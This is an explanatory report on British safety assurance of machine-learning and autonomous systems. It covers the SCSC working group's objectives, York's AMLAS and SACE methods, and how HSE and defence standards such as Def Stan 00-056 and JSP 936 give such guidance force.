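# The Safety-Critical Systems Club and UK Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems

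## The club and its objectives for autonomous systems

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network for people who work on systems whose failure can kill or injure, such as aircraft controls, railway signalling, nuclear plant and medical devices. Running since 1991, it includes engineers from many industries, academics, firms that sell safety tools and services, and some regulators. Individual membership costs £149 a year, according to the club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025). Members get seminars, publications and a three-day annual symposium.

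Volunteers in working groups write the club's guidance. SCSC's *Working Groups* web page lists thirteen groups, on subjects including multicore processors and safety culture, and gives their purposes as sharing good practice, writing guidance and influencing standards. The club has no power to regulate and does not certify anything. In the front matter of SCSC (2022), the club's guidance on autonomous systems, the authors and publishers disclaim liability and tell readers to "rely on their own skill and judgement". The views are the authors' own, and not necessarily those of their employers or the club. Any authority the guidance has must therefore come from engineers who choose to use it, or from a customer or regulator who points them to it.

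### Safety cases, GSN and ALARP

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For a hospital infusion pump, the top claim might be that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose on an adult ward. Claims about the flow sensor, the software's dose limit and the nurses' training would support it, each backed by test results or records. If the pump were moved to a children's ward, the argument would have to be redone. The club's publications often use the term "assurance case", which means the same kind of argument about any property, including safety.

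Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument. Claims go in boxes, and lines run down from each claim to the sub-claims that support it. Every branch should end in evidence, so a claim about the pump's sensor with no test report under it is visibly unsupported, though a tidy diagram can still rest on poor evidence. The club maintains the GSN standard, and its Assurance Cases Working Group published version 3.0 in May 2021, according to the SCSC newsletter.

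ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the UK test for whether a risk has been reduced far enough. The people responsible must keep adding safeguards until the money, time or trouble the next one requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For example, they would clearly have to add a cheap alarm that would catch a likely overdose, but they would not have to rebuild a hospital ward to guard against a one-in-a-billion fault.

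The test belongs to a style of law that dates from the 1970s. Slides by NCC Group (2026), a security and assurance firm, describe how British workplace safety used to rely on a mass of prescriptive rules, which were hard to keep up to date with new technology. In the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, Parliament set a goal instead, so engineers have to work out, and then defend, what counts as enough. Guidance with no legal force can matter a good deal here, because it gives them something to measure their judgement against.

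### Why the club formed a working group

By 2017 the club had set up its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG). In the group's terms of reference, Rob Alexander of the University of York explained that it was set up because current practices and standards did not deal adequately with autonomous systems or the technologies behind them, and accepted methods of analysis might not be practical for those technologies (Alexander (2018), in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*).

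Machine learning causes most of the difficulty. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can code them without ambiguity, and trace every test back through these requirements. For a learned component, developers supply examples, and a training process searches for a function that fits them. Nobody writes the low-level requirements that the older standards rely on, so tests can't be traced back through them.

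Alexander opened the group to anyone who asked, whether or not they belonged to the club. Members would meet three or four times a year and update their guidance annually until formal standards caught up. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) explained the group's approach in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, presented at that year's symposium. Some members had seen earlier initiatives fail, "drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and the group's rules seem to draw on those failures. Members would not debate where automation ends and autonomy begins, and they would leave ordinary safety engineering to existing standards. Following the model of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, they would state what a developer must achieve but not how to achieve it.

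The same paper sorted the problems by difficulty. Alexander and colleagues thought engineers were close to solving some, such as detecting when the images reaching a hospital classifier no longer resemble those in its training set. Others had no clear route to a solution. For instance, nobody could say how independent the validation team and its data had to be, and there was no agreed list of typical machine-learning errors to test for. The last group, which might have no solution, included systems that keep learning in service and self-driving cars from rival makers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. The authors judged that solving only the easy problems would probably not allow the safe deployment of "anything of note".

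They also bluntly criticised proposed shortcuts. One is to let self-driving cars accumulate miles until the statistics prove them safe. They argued that this evidence cannot be tied to particular parts of the design, so any change to the system invalidates all of it. Most of the miles are also uneventful, and the emergencies are what matter. The claim about changes is probably too strong, and the group's later SCSC guidance allows some confidence to carry over from tests of an earlier version of an algorithm, though less with each new version. Another shortcut is to examine a machine as one would a learner driver. But an examiner relies on people extending their training to new situations in familiar ways, and changes to an image too slight to mislead a person can flip a neural network's answer.

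### Four editions and a successor group

In January 2018 the group published SCSC's *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a survey of the problems that was meant to set the scope of the guidance. The guidance, numbered SCSC-153, followed a year later as SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019). It contained a small set of objectives for what the group calls the computation level, roughly the learned component and the software and hardware that run it. The group offered them as a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice", meaning practice that a regulator accepts as a benchmark. The next edition, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020), added objectives for two further levels, the surrounding architecture and the complete platform.

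The third edition, SCSC-153B of January 2022, drew on trials of the second in "a number of projects". The trials led the group to clarify one platform objective, which now requires a definition of acceptably safe behaviour, and to drop another that the clearer wording had made unnecessary. The edition also added more than twenty references, advice on reinforcement learning (in which a system tries actions and learns which ones earn rewards), and comparisons with other guidance, including AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components.

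Version 4, SCSC-153C, is dated 2 February 2024 and appears to be the latest. By then the planned yearly update had become one every two years. According to the SCSC newsletter of May 2025, this edition was the culmination of the old group's work, and a successor group, the Safe AI Working Group, started at the 2024 symposium under Alan Simpson of the consultancy Ebeni. The new group has a wider remit, which covers safety systems that use AI and those that engineers develop with AI's help.

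The club uses two names for its working group. It is usually the "Safe AI Working Group" in the newsletter and the 2026 symposium programme, but the *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* on its own web page. That page still presents version 3 of the guidance as current, so an engineer who starts there will download a superseded edition.

### Three levels

The 2022 edition shows most fully how the objectives work. The computation level, at the bottom, covers turning an input into an output. Work at this level aims for fault prevention through good data, a suitable algorithm, adequate testing, and sound code and chips. The autonomy architecture level, above it, covers the parts of the system that surround a computation. It aims for fault tolerance, since some faults will get through. The platform level covers requirements for what the finished system should and should not do to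 the people and things around it.

One of the two examples in SCSC is a medical diagnosis application. The computation classifies an image as benign or malignant. The architecture checks the integrity of each incoming image and may run several classifiers in parallel. The platform is the whole application, including the scanner, the patient records and the network that connects them. For a self-driving car, route planning would be a computation, and a sanity check on the planned route would be part of the architecture.

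The group used the levels to find objectives and does not expect developers to organise their work around them. Developers are expected to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to argue for treating it lightly. The group deliberately used words like "appropriate" and "suitable", and developers must justify how they interpret them. This wording lets the same text apply to both hospitals and shipyards, but a generous interpretation will be accepted unless an assessor or a customer challenges it.

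### Training data as a requirement nobody can read

The computation level has nineteen objectives. The first four, COM1-1 to COM1-4, concern data and depart furthest from older practice. SCSC's reason is that training data encodes the requirements the algorithm must satisfy, but only implicitly, as pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

Nobody writes rules telling an image classifier which edges or textures make a lesion suspicious; it learns this from labelled images. If most of the malignant examples came from one hospital's scanner, training would reward the model for recognising the scanner, and a doctor could look through every image, agree with every label, and never notice. A reviewer could find and delete a bad line in a written specification, but with training data the best anybody can do is argue, from how the team gathered and examined it, that a model will probably learn the right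 thing from it.

Under COM1-1, developers should acquire and control data appropriately. They should be able to say where the data came from and under what conditions it was acquired, and protect it from accidental or unauthorised changes. They should check any outside data for poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few crafted samples that give the trained model a hidden weakness. They should also deal with uncertainty in the labels. For example, one labeller may call a person walking beside a bicycle a pedestrian, while another may call them a cyclist.

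COM1-2 requires that pre-processing introduce no errors. Before training, software may fill in missing values or put measurements on a common scale, and a mistake there carries through to every later stage. This is the most conventional of the four objectives, since pre-processing usually runs on ordinary software, and ordinary assurance methods apply to it.

COM1-3 covers whether the data captures the behaviour that the particular algorithm needs. For example, a clean, well-controlled set of road signs is useless for teaching a machine to recognise emotions. The suggested work includes plotting the data, examining typical and outlying samples, checking for rare but important cases, and reviewing the findings with domain experts. Surprisingly, a system that reads British traffic signs may become more robust if its training data includes foreign ones.

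COM1-4 calls for protection against distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers worked with. Alexander and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the hospital buys a new scanner. In prior probability shift, the mix of answers changes, perhaps because doctors start referring sicker patients. In concept shift, the link between input and answer changes. For example, pathologists might redraw the line between benign and malignant, making some previously correct labels wrong.

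Detecting any of these shifts requires statistical methods, so developers have to trade false alarms against missed shifts. A crude comparison of distributions can also mislead. For example, if a set of numbers is symmetric about zero, reversing every sign reverses their meaning but leaves the distribution unchanged. An architecture-level objective on tolerating inputs that do not match the training data covers how the system should respond once it detects a shift.

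### The classifier at "Basic" and "Very High"

How much of this a project needs depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. An appendix to the 2022 edition illustrates two settings for the computation-level objectives, "Basic" and "Very High". "Basic" is roughly the least that any project should do, and suits a computation of very low criticality, such as one that a high-integrity subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. The table below applies the SCSC activities for data control and distribution shift to the image classifier.

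| Objective | Activities at Basic | Added at Very High |
|---|---|---|
| COM1-1, data control | Document how the team acquired the images; store them so that nobody can change them by accident | Record metadata; verify the collection software; check outside data for poisoning and for differences of meaning; reflect uncertainty where appropriate; block unauthorised changes |
| COM1-4, distribution shift | Summarise the data so that staff can detect a shift across many images | Make a shift detectable from a single image; test that the detection methods are adequate |

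When the new scanner arrives, a hospital using Basic can expect to learn of a shift only after a run of images, by which time some patients may already have their results. That delay is tolerable if a radiologist reads every image independently. It is not tolerable if the classifier's output alone starts or withholds treatment, and the single-image check is then justified. Alexander and colleagues, who built their paper around a similar imaging system, pointed out that it has no output that is always safe to fall back on. A false "malignant" exposes a healthy person to unpleasant treatment, while a false "benign" delays a sick patient's care, as can a request for another scan.

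A weakness of Basic is that nobody has to test whether the shift detector works. At Very High, all three activities under COM1-4 would still miss a pure concept shift if the team monitored only the images, because the images look the same as before. To catch it, a hospital needs outcome data, such as biopsy results or a count of "all-clear" patients who later fall ill. Alexander and colleagues suggested this kind of follow-up, and the guidance asks for operational monitoring at platform level, but a team that worked only from the tailoring table could overlook it.

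Across all four data objectives, the appendix lists 22 activities at Very High and seven at Basic. It sets no numerical thresholds for how large a shift should raise an alarm or how many false alarms are too many. The authors put the scheme in an appendix because they had less confidence in it than in the objectives.

### Limits the authors admit

SCSC says its objectives have a much stronger justification in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use". It compared them with peer-reviewed work and other guidance, which is a fair way to find omissions but cannot show that a system built to the objectives is any safer. The trials might have helped show this, but SCSC does not name the projects, so an outsider cannot tell which industries took part, what the work cost, or whether any objective exposed a fault that the developers would otherwise have missed.

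Their list of known issues also includes limited guidance on integrating software with other software or with hardware. For many objectives, it was unclear how best to satisfy them or demonstrate that they had been satisfied. The treatment of algorithms that keep learning in service remained "somewhat opaque", which is unsurprising given where the group had placed that problem in 2018.

The guidance also deliberately excludes law, the detail of certification, ethics and staff competence, on the ground that it should supplement an organisation's existing safety management. This reasoning is sound for a firm that already has a safety management system, but weaker for a software start-up entering medicine or transport for the first time. The omission of competence is especially awkward because so many of the activities at Very High depend on the judgement of domain experts.

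Version 4 seems to change little of this. The abstract of SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) repeats the exclusions for legal matters and staff competence, and the group announces no new trials there. However, the group moved the comparisons with other guidance into a separate document, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), which it will not update, explaining that confidence in the content "has been established". This wording is firmer than it was two years earlier, and the group gives no new evidence from practice alongside it.

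### The club as a meeting place

For many members, the symposium probably matters as much as any document. SCSC (2026) reported one of its largest attendances for the 34th symposium, held in York from 10 to 12 February 2026. AI and autonomy filled the last day, and the SCSC programme shows two rather different interests under that heading.

The first is how to assure systems that contain AI. Simon Burton of the University of York gave a keynote on assurance for AI-based autonomy. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University gave another on the safety of "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, also from York, spoke on general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. The day before, Carmen Carlan and Mark Sujan ran an hour-long session on the qualification, assurance and practical limits of large language models in such settings.

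The second interest is using AI to do safety engineering. A team from the consultancy BMT asked whether careful prompting could produce a credible HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which specialists work through a design asking what would happen if each flow or signal were absent, excessive or reversed. Anne Seldon looked at language models in developing safety concepts, Oscar Slotosch at an AI-based chain of development tools, and a second BMT team at whether AI could use retrieved documents to help prevent accidents. Judging by the titles, five of the day's eleven talks were about using AI in engineering or safety work and five were about the safety of AI or autonomous systems. The eleventh, on AI that monitors data from space robots, could belong to either group.

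The two interests need different evidence, though they are easily confused. An engineer assuring a classifier has to show how it behaves in use. When a language model has helped to write a HAZOP, the concern is that the model left out a hazard and no reviewer noticed. The plant under study may contain no AI.

Members still lack answers on assurance. Discussion at a club seminar on the EU's AI Act, held in Brussels in October 2025, opened with the observation that aviation has no recognised way to certify AI for safety-critical use, according to the report in SCSC's *Seminar* (2026). Practical use is going ahead without one, and in June 2026 the club held a one-day workshop in London, SCSC's *How to Make the Most of AI*, to show safety engineers how to get more from generative tools. The speakers included Alan Simpson of the Safe AI Working Group, and the exercises included a hazard analysis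 of an imaginary autonomous drone for inspecting railways.

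## York's methods and how they compare with the club's

The club's working group left developers to decide how to argue that they had met its objectives. Over the same years, researchers at the University of York wrote methods that also set out the argument. University of York (2017) announced the programme behind this work, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), on 9 November 2017 as a £12 million partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on engineering safety. The programme officially launched on 5 July 2018, with John McDermid as director (University of York, *AAIP press release*, 2018).

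The programme included demonstrator projects, in which partners worked on assuring autonomous systems in their own industries. There have been 26 since 2018, in fields including shipping, space and healthcare, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) succeeded the AAIP in spring 2024 (launch notice on the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* news page). The Foundation's £13.9 million grant runs from 2017 to 2028 and so covers both, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

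### AMLAS and the pedestrian crossing

York released AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in February 2021. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the assurance work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers use the evidence they have just produced to fill in a template for one part of a safety case. The templates, written in GSN, combine into a safety case for the learned component. Several of the guidance's examples concern a self-driving car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing.

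Stage 1, scoping, determines which of the whole car's safety requirements the detector must satisfy. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it "in their correct position". This requirement deliberately includes no machine-learning metric and would apply to any kind of detector. It could be less demanding if another, conventional component also detected pedestrians.

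In stage 2, safety requirements, developers translate this into something they can measure on a model. The detector draws a box around each person in the image, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The component must place a specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in each frame, and detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also perform as required across the expected range of lighting, and identify people whatever their pose. Domain experts then review these requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that meeting them would make the car safe.

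This translation is probably the hardest step to justify. Hawkins and colleagues do not show how 0.93 follows from the requirement at 50 metres. Plain accuracy also counts missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there as equal errors, although the guidance warns that some errors matter more. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a later journal article by the same team (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), gives fuller reasoning for stop signs. Engineers could start from how many signs a careful driver might miss in 1,000 miles, then allow for how many signs the car will meet and how many frames will show each one. The article requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but it omits the intermediate figures, so a reader cannot check the 95%. It then combines this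 and two other requirements into one machine-learning score, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics among their open questions. At the club's 2025 symposium, Sepeedeh Shahbeigi, also of York, reviewed existing methods for deriving such requirements and identified limitations, according to the University of York's *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium* (2025).

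Stage 3 is data management. Developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced their data must be. For a vehicle, the images must come from a camera positioned like the car's own and be taken at all times of day, in lighting from sunlight to street lamps. Labellers might have to mark each pedestrian's position at the point of the body nearest the road. The public dataset JAAD shows pedestrians in many poses but at few types of crossing, so a team that uses it may have to explain why that is enough. Full coverage is rarely possible. In another example, 43 road signs seen at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations.

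The team needs three sets of data. Developers build the model with the first and test it themselves with the second. The third is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to break the model and don't share their findings with the developers, who could otherwise fix the particular images that fail without fixing the general weakness.

In stage 4, model learning, developers train candidate models, record their decisions and choose among the models that pass the internal tests. If a model fails more often on images in bright sunlight, they may have to go back and collect more of them. In stage 5, model verification, verifiers use the hidden data and run at least one check for every safety requirement. They can add mathematical proofs, but these may cover very little. For example, a proof that a network gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is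 almost no evidence of how well it will work in rain.

In Stage 6, deployment, engineers put the model into the car and test the two together. They also predict the model's errors and design the car to tolerate them. For instance, a pedestrian may be hidden behind another object for a few frames, and the car can ignore the gap in detection because people do not disappear. If the detector is only meant for daylight, the car must monitor light levels and hand control back to a human driver when they fall too low.

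In another example from this stage, a detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. (The 80% differs from the earlier 0.93 because the examples are separate.) If each frame were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames share the same glare and parked van, so the real gain could be much smaller.

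| Stage | Main evidence | Claim in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and its environment; the requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated safety requirements in that environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Results of expert review or simulation | The machine-learning requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones |
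| 3. Data management | Justification of the data requirements; a log of how the team produced the data; validation results | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Development log; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Model verification | Test results or proofs; a log showing independence from the developers | The model meets each requirement on data the developers have not seen |
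| 6. Deployment | Log of predicted errors; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use |

The arguments about data and learning are separate from the main argument. Even good data cannot show that a model is safe, but a reviewer has reason to doubt a good test result if the data is poor.

### Beyond supervised learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it enters service. They thought their advice on requirements and data might also help with reinforcement learning. However, a system that learns from rewards has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so much of stage 3 would need rethinking. In July 2025, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues introduced AMLAS-RL, York's extension for such systems, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement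 Learning Components*. They consider reinforcement learning well suited to physical systems in complex, changing surroundings that engineers cannot easily model.

The NHS in England has published supplementary guidance on AMLAS for healthcare. The 2025 article also revised the deployment stage. Developers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software and operating conditions, and check them in service. For example, a model may lose accuracy when engineers compress it to fit a car's computer, so they have to rerun the verification tests on that computer. The method is still not mainly meant for large language models.

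### What SACE adds

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car have already been set correctly. York's second method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers how to derive and defend those requirements. York first issued it in July 2022. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the current version, 1.1 of July 2026, and mainly revises the last stage. SACE covers the work from the first concept of a system to the requirements for its subsystems, as well as verification of the subsystems and the whole system. Hawkins explained in University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) that a safety case built with AMLAS fits inside the SACE safety case for the whole system.

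The method has eight stages. Developers define where and how the system will operate, then identify the hazardous scenarios that could arise there. They write a "safe operating concept", which specifies safe behaviour in those conditions, and derive safety requirements from it. The next two stages cover the design and the failures it could introduce. The seventh covers operation outside the intended conditions, and the eighth covers verification.

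For the pedestrian detector, SACE's stage on operating outside the intended conditions probably adds the most to AMLAS. Under AMLAS, the car hands over to a driver when the light fades. Under SACE, the developers must also show that the car will recognise the limits of its intended conditions and that the handover is safe. They need a strategy for minimising risk outside those conditions, which would have to cover a driver who fails to respond.

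Hawkins and colleagues leave out safety management after deployment and the extra problems of several autonomous systems working together. They also assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, though they give good reasons why one is hard to find, including that people may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a person. So a team could complete all eight stages without settling whether a car slightly safer than the average driver is safe enough.

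### Trials of the methods

Most of the published trials concern AMLAS. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues, a team outside York, used it to build a safety case for the learned component of an emergency brake that stops for pedestrians. The full AMLAS process yields 34 items of evidence. The team stressed the importance of context and safety requirements, especially alongside further evaluation in simulation, and found that AMLAS let them repeat stages systematically as they learned more.

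Paterson and colleagues describe three other applications. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. They then turned the hazard into specific requirements, including constraints on how the model learned. Hawkins and another group applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system and built the argument around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm.

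The most telling case may be a system, already in clinical use, that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, staff found hazards that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to its original hazard analysis. The case supports repeating the stages, since even a careful first pass can miss a hazard.

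These are single cases, and Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability". The results do not show whether a team using AMLAS finds more hazards than an equally careful team without it. There is less evidence for SACE, and version 1.1 still refers to "planned case studies" four years after the first issue.

### The working group's comparison

In the January 2022 edition of its guidance, the working group checked the guidance against each of the 18 objectives that AMLAS lists across its six stages. It found counterparts for twelve. For example, the club's objectives on acquiring and pre-processing data covered the generation of datasets, and its architecture objectives on faulty inputs and outputs covered integration. The group set aside the other six, one from each stage, because they require developers to write part of a safety argument. It concluded that its guidance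 "suitably covered" the topics in AMLAS.

The main difference between the two approaches is that AMLAS gives developers an order of work, a list of documents and a structure for the argument, while the club lists outcomes and leaves the rest to them. The club says Version 4 keeps to this policy. An established aircraft firm might find the club's list easier to fit around its existing process. A start-up that has never written a safety case would probably get more from AMLAS.

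Guidance documents that cover the same topics can still disagree on substance, as AMLAS and the club's guidance do on verification data. In AMLAS, it is essential to keep this data from the developers. The club defines it as a separate but "possibly overlapping" set, so the developers might already have used some of it. The comparison did not cover this difference, partly because the club's guidance does not clearly separate developing a model from verifying it.

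SCSC also compared its objectives with the AAIP Body of Knowledge, York's wider structure for assuring robots and autonomous systems, and found gaps in both. York's structure had no obvious place for fleets, where one bad update could put the same fault into every vehicle, and nothing that matched the club's four objectives on software and computing hardware. The club had deliberately left regulation, ethics and the decision to accept a risk out of its objectives.

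The club also had no objective for managing "assurance deficits", gaps in the evidence that leave a claim in doubt. It expected developers to deal with these as they worked through the other objectives. That seems optimistic, since a team could produce some evidence for every objective without asking how much doubt remained.

The group dropped these comparisons from version 4, but members have continued to look through new standards informally, according to SCSC. The mappings apply only to the first version of AMLAS, not to AMLAS-RL, SACE or the revised deployment stage of AMLAS.

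### The same people on both sides

Some of the same people worked on both sets of guidance, which makes their broad agreement weaker evidence. Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS and SACE, contributed to the club's 2022 edition, which contains the comparison with AMLAS. That edition does not list him as a contributor to earlier editions. Mike Parsons also contributed to the 2022 edition, reviewed AMLAS and co-wrote SACE. Rob Alexander, who set out the working group's purpose, co-wrote SACE 1.1 but not the first issue by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022).

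Hawkins and colleagues thank twelve people by name for reviewing AMLAS. Four of them, Parsons, Rob Ashmore, Roger Rivett and Mark Sujan, also contributed to the club's 2022 edition. Ashmore, of the government's defence laboratory Dstl, wrote a survey of machine-learning assurance with two of the York team. Paterson and colleagues call the survey the initial basis for AMLAS, and the club's guidance also cites it.

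The two groups also recommend each other's work. AMLAS directs readers to the club's 2020 edition, and SACE 1.1 directs them to the 2022 edition, which the club had replaced more than two years earlier. The overlap is not improper in such a small field, and it probably helped both groups avoid contradicting each other. But it also means the match mainly shows consistency, and both documents could be missing a hazard that these experts overlooked.

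A better test in the same edition uses work by Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who are not on the club's lists of contributors. They had examined which requirements of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, machine learning would affect, and what new requirements it would need. SCSC found that its objectives covered all of these except those it had intentionally left out of scope at that level. The working group still judged the match itself, but the list of requirements came from outside the group.

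## Defence standards and sector regulators

The working group offered its objectives as a first step towards recognised good practice, but the club cannot give them that status. For most British workplaces, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, makes that decision. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for inspectors, defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case.

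### How guidance gains force

An Approved Code of Practice has a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE's own guidance also counts as recognised good practice. HSE may also recognise as good practice guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as ISO, and guidance agreed by a body representing an industry or occupation, such as a trade federation or professional institution.

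SCSC-153 could qualify only under the last of these headings. Even there the club might have trouble, because the guidance presents its contents as the authors' views, not necessarily those of the club or the authors' employers.

Recognition would change what a firm has to prove. Inspectors expect relevant good practice as a minimum and may accept it as all or part of the demonstration that a risk is ALARP. A firm that uses another approach must show that the resulting risks are no greater. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations, a firm need not work through costs, technical feasibility and remaining risk for itself where good practice fully covers a hazard, though it keeps the legal duty.

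For example, a warehouse truck may use a learned detector to avoid people. If HSE had recognised the club's objectives, a manufacturer that ignored distribution shift would have to explain why its trucks were just as safe. Without that recognition, the manufacturer can still cite the objectives in its favour, but an inspector is not obliged to treat them as a benchmark.

HSE also requires good practice to be clear about where it applies and to take account of cost, feasibility and how well the proposed measures control the risk. It should favour removing hazards and adding physical engineering controls over relying on procedures or protective equipment. SCSC-153 is written down and has a stated scope, but it sets objectives and leaves developers to choose the measures, so an inspector would find it hard to say how much risk remains in a system that meets every objective.

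Firms must look for further measures in high-hazard situations that good practice does not fully cover. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. This is a problem for machine learning because much of the evidence for a learned component is a success rate on test data.

HSE may reword the tests. In June 2025 it announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had only minor updates in 2003 (HSE, 2025). It does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

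### Defence Standard 00-056

In defence, a contract can make guidance binding more directly. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets out what contractors must do when the ministry writes it into their contracts. Part 1, at Issue 8, contains the requirements, and Part 2, at Issue 6, gives guidance on complying with them. Both are dated 14 October 2023 and appear to be current.

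The main change in Issue 8 was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements, to avoid commercial ambiguity. The ministry can still remove or adapt clauses for a particular contract. Bidders must submit a matrix that shows which clauses they will meet and justifies any they will not.

The contractor must produce a safety case for the product, service or system, whatever the technology. This includes pumps, ships and software, even when bought off the shelf. The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument, and the engineering work must be able to reveal evidence against the system as well as for it. The final judgement that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is made not by the contractor but by an "accountable person", who has formal responsibility for the activity and the power to make safety decisions.

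Part 1 deals with machine learning mainly in explanatory notes. Suppose a contractor is providing an uncrewed supply truck that has a learned pedestrian detector. Its hazard log, the running record of hazards and how the contractor has dealt with them, would include hitting a soldier on foot. The contractor derives a safety requirement for the detector. It would normally trace that requirement down into the software, but it cannot trace it all the way through a learned detector.

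The notes allow for this possibility. The contractor must then preserve the intent of the requirement, document its approach in the safety management plan, and provide "alternative arguments" that keep the hazard log valid. The Ministry of Defence does not explain in the notes what a good alternative argument would contain. According to another note, autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so the contractor has to analyse each unexpected behaviour and decide whether it is harmless or evidence that the system is unsafe.

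AMLAS could supply such an argument, and the standard allows contractors to use outside standards or good practice if they show that these suit the contract and resolve any differences from 00-056. According to a note, contractors may have to borrow emerging practice from another industry for new technologies. The contractor records its choices in the safety management plan, which the ministry must agree, and auditors check whether the contractor has carried out the plan. A contractor that commits to AMLAS or SCSC-153 in its plan therefore takes on an obligation for that project, even though neither document has legal force of its own. This is probably the easiest way for the club's guidance to become binding, and the public would usually not see it happen.

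### What JSP 936 adds for AI

The Ministry of Defence's own staff must also follow its internal rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The ministry calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. Part 1 covers uses ranging from target recognition to language models in human resources, but excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of ordinary office tools.

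JSP 936 keeps the existing safety rules. Where appropriate, teams must show compliance with Defence Standard 00-056 and with Defence Standard 00-055, which covers software and other programmable elements. Its additions concern the ways AI differs from ordinary software.

The most useful addition for the supply truck addresses the break in requirements traceability. Where a system learns a behaviour, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. The team must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole truck.

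Teams must produce separate training, test and verification data, and JSP 936 recommends that they maintain the three sets independently. A separate team uses the verification data to check the model, and the Ministry of Defence recommends collecting this data separately where possible. JSP 936 is closer here to AMLAS than to the club's guidance, which allows the verification set to overlap with the others.

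If the truck began as a civilian product, the team must identify how military use differs from the conditions its designers had in mind, and test how far performance falls. A detector trained on city pedestrians might miss a soldier in camouflage lying beside a track. An enemy might also try to fool the detector. The team must show that the truck behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the intended conditions, and monitor the truck's surroundings and the AI's performance once the truck is in use.

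JSP 936 also partly answers the question of how safe is safe enough, which SACE leaves open. When AI replaces a person or an older system, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". "Globally" presumably means that the AI may perform worse in some situations if it is no worse overall, which could be hard to defend to the people who bear the extra risk.

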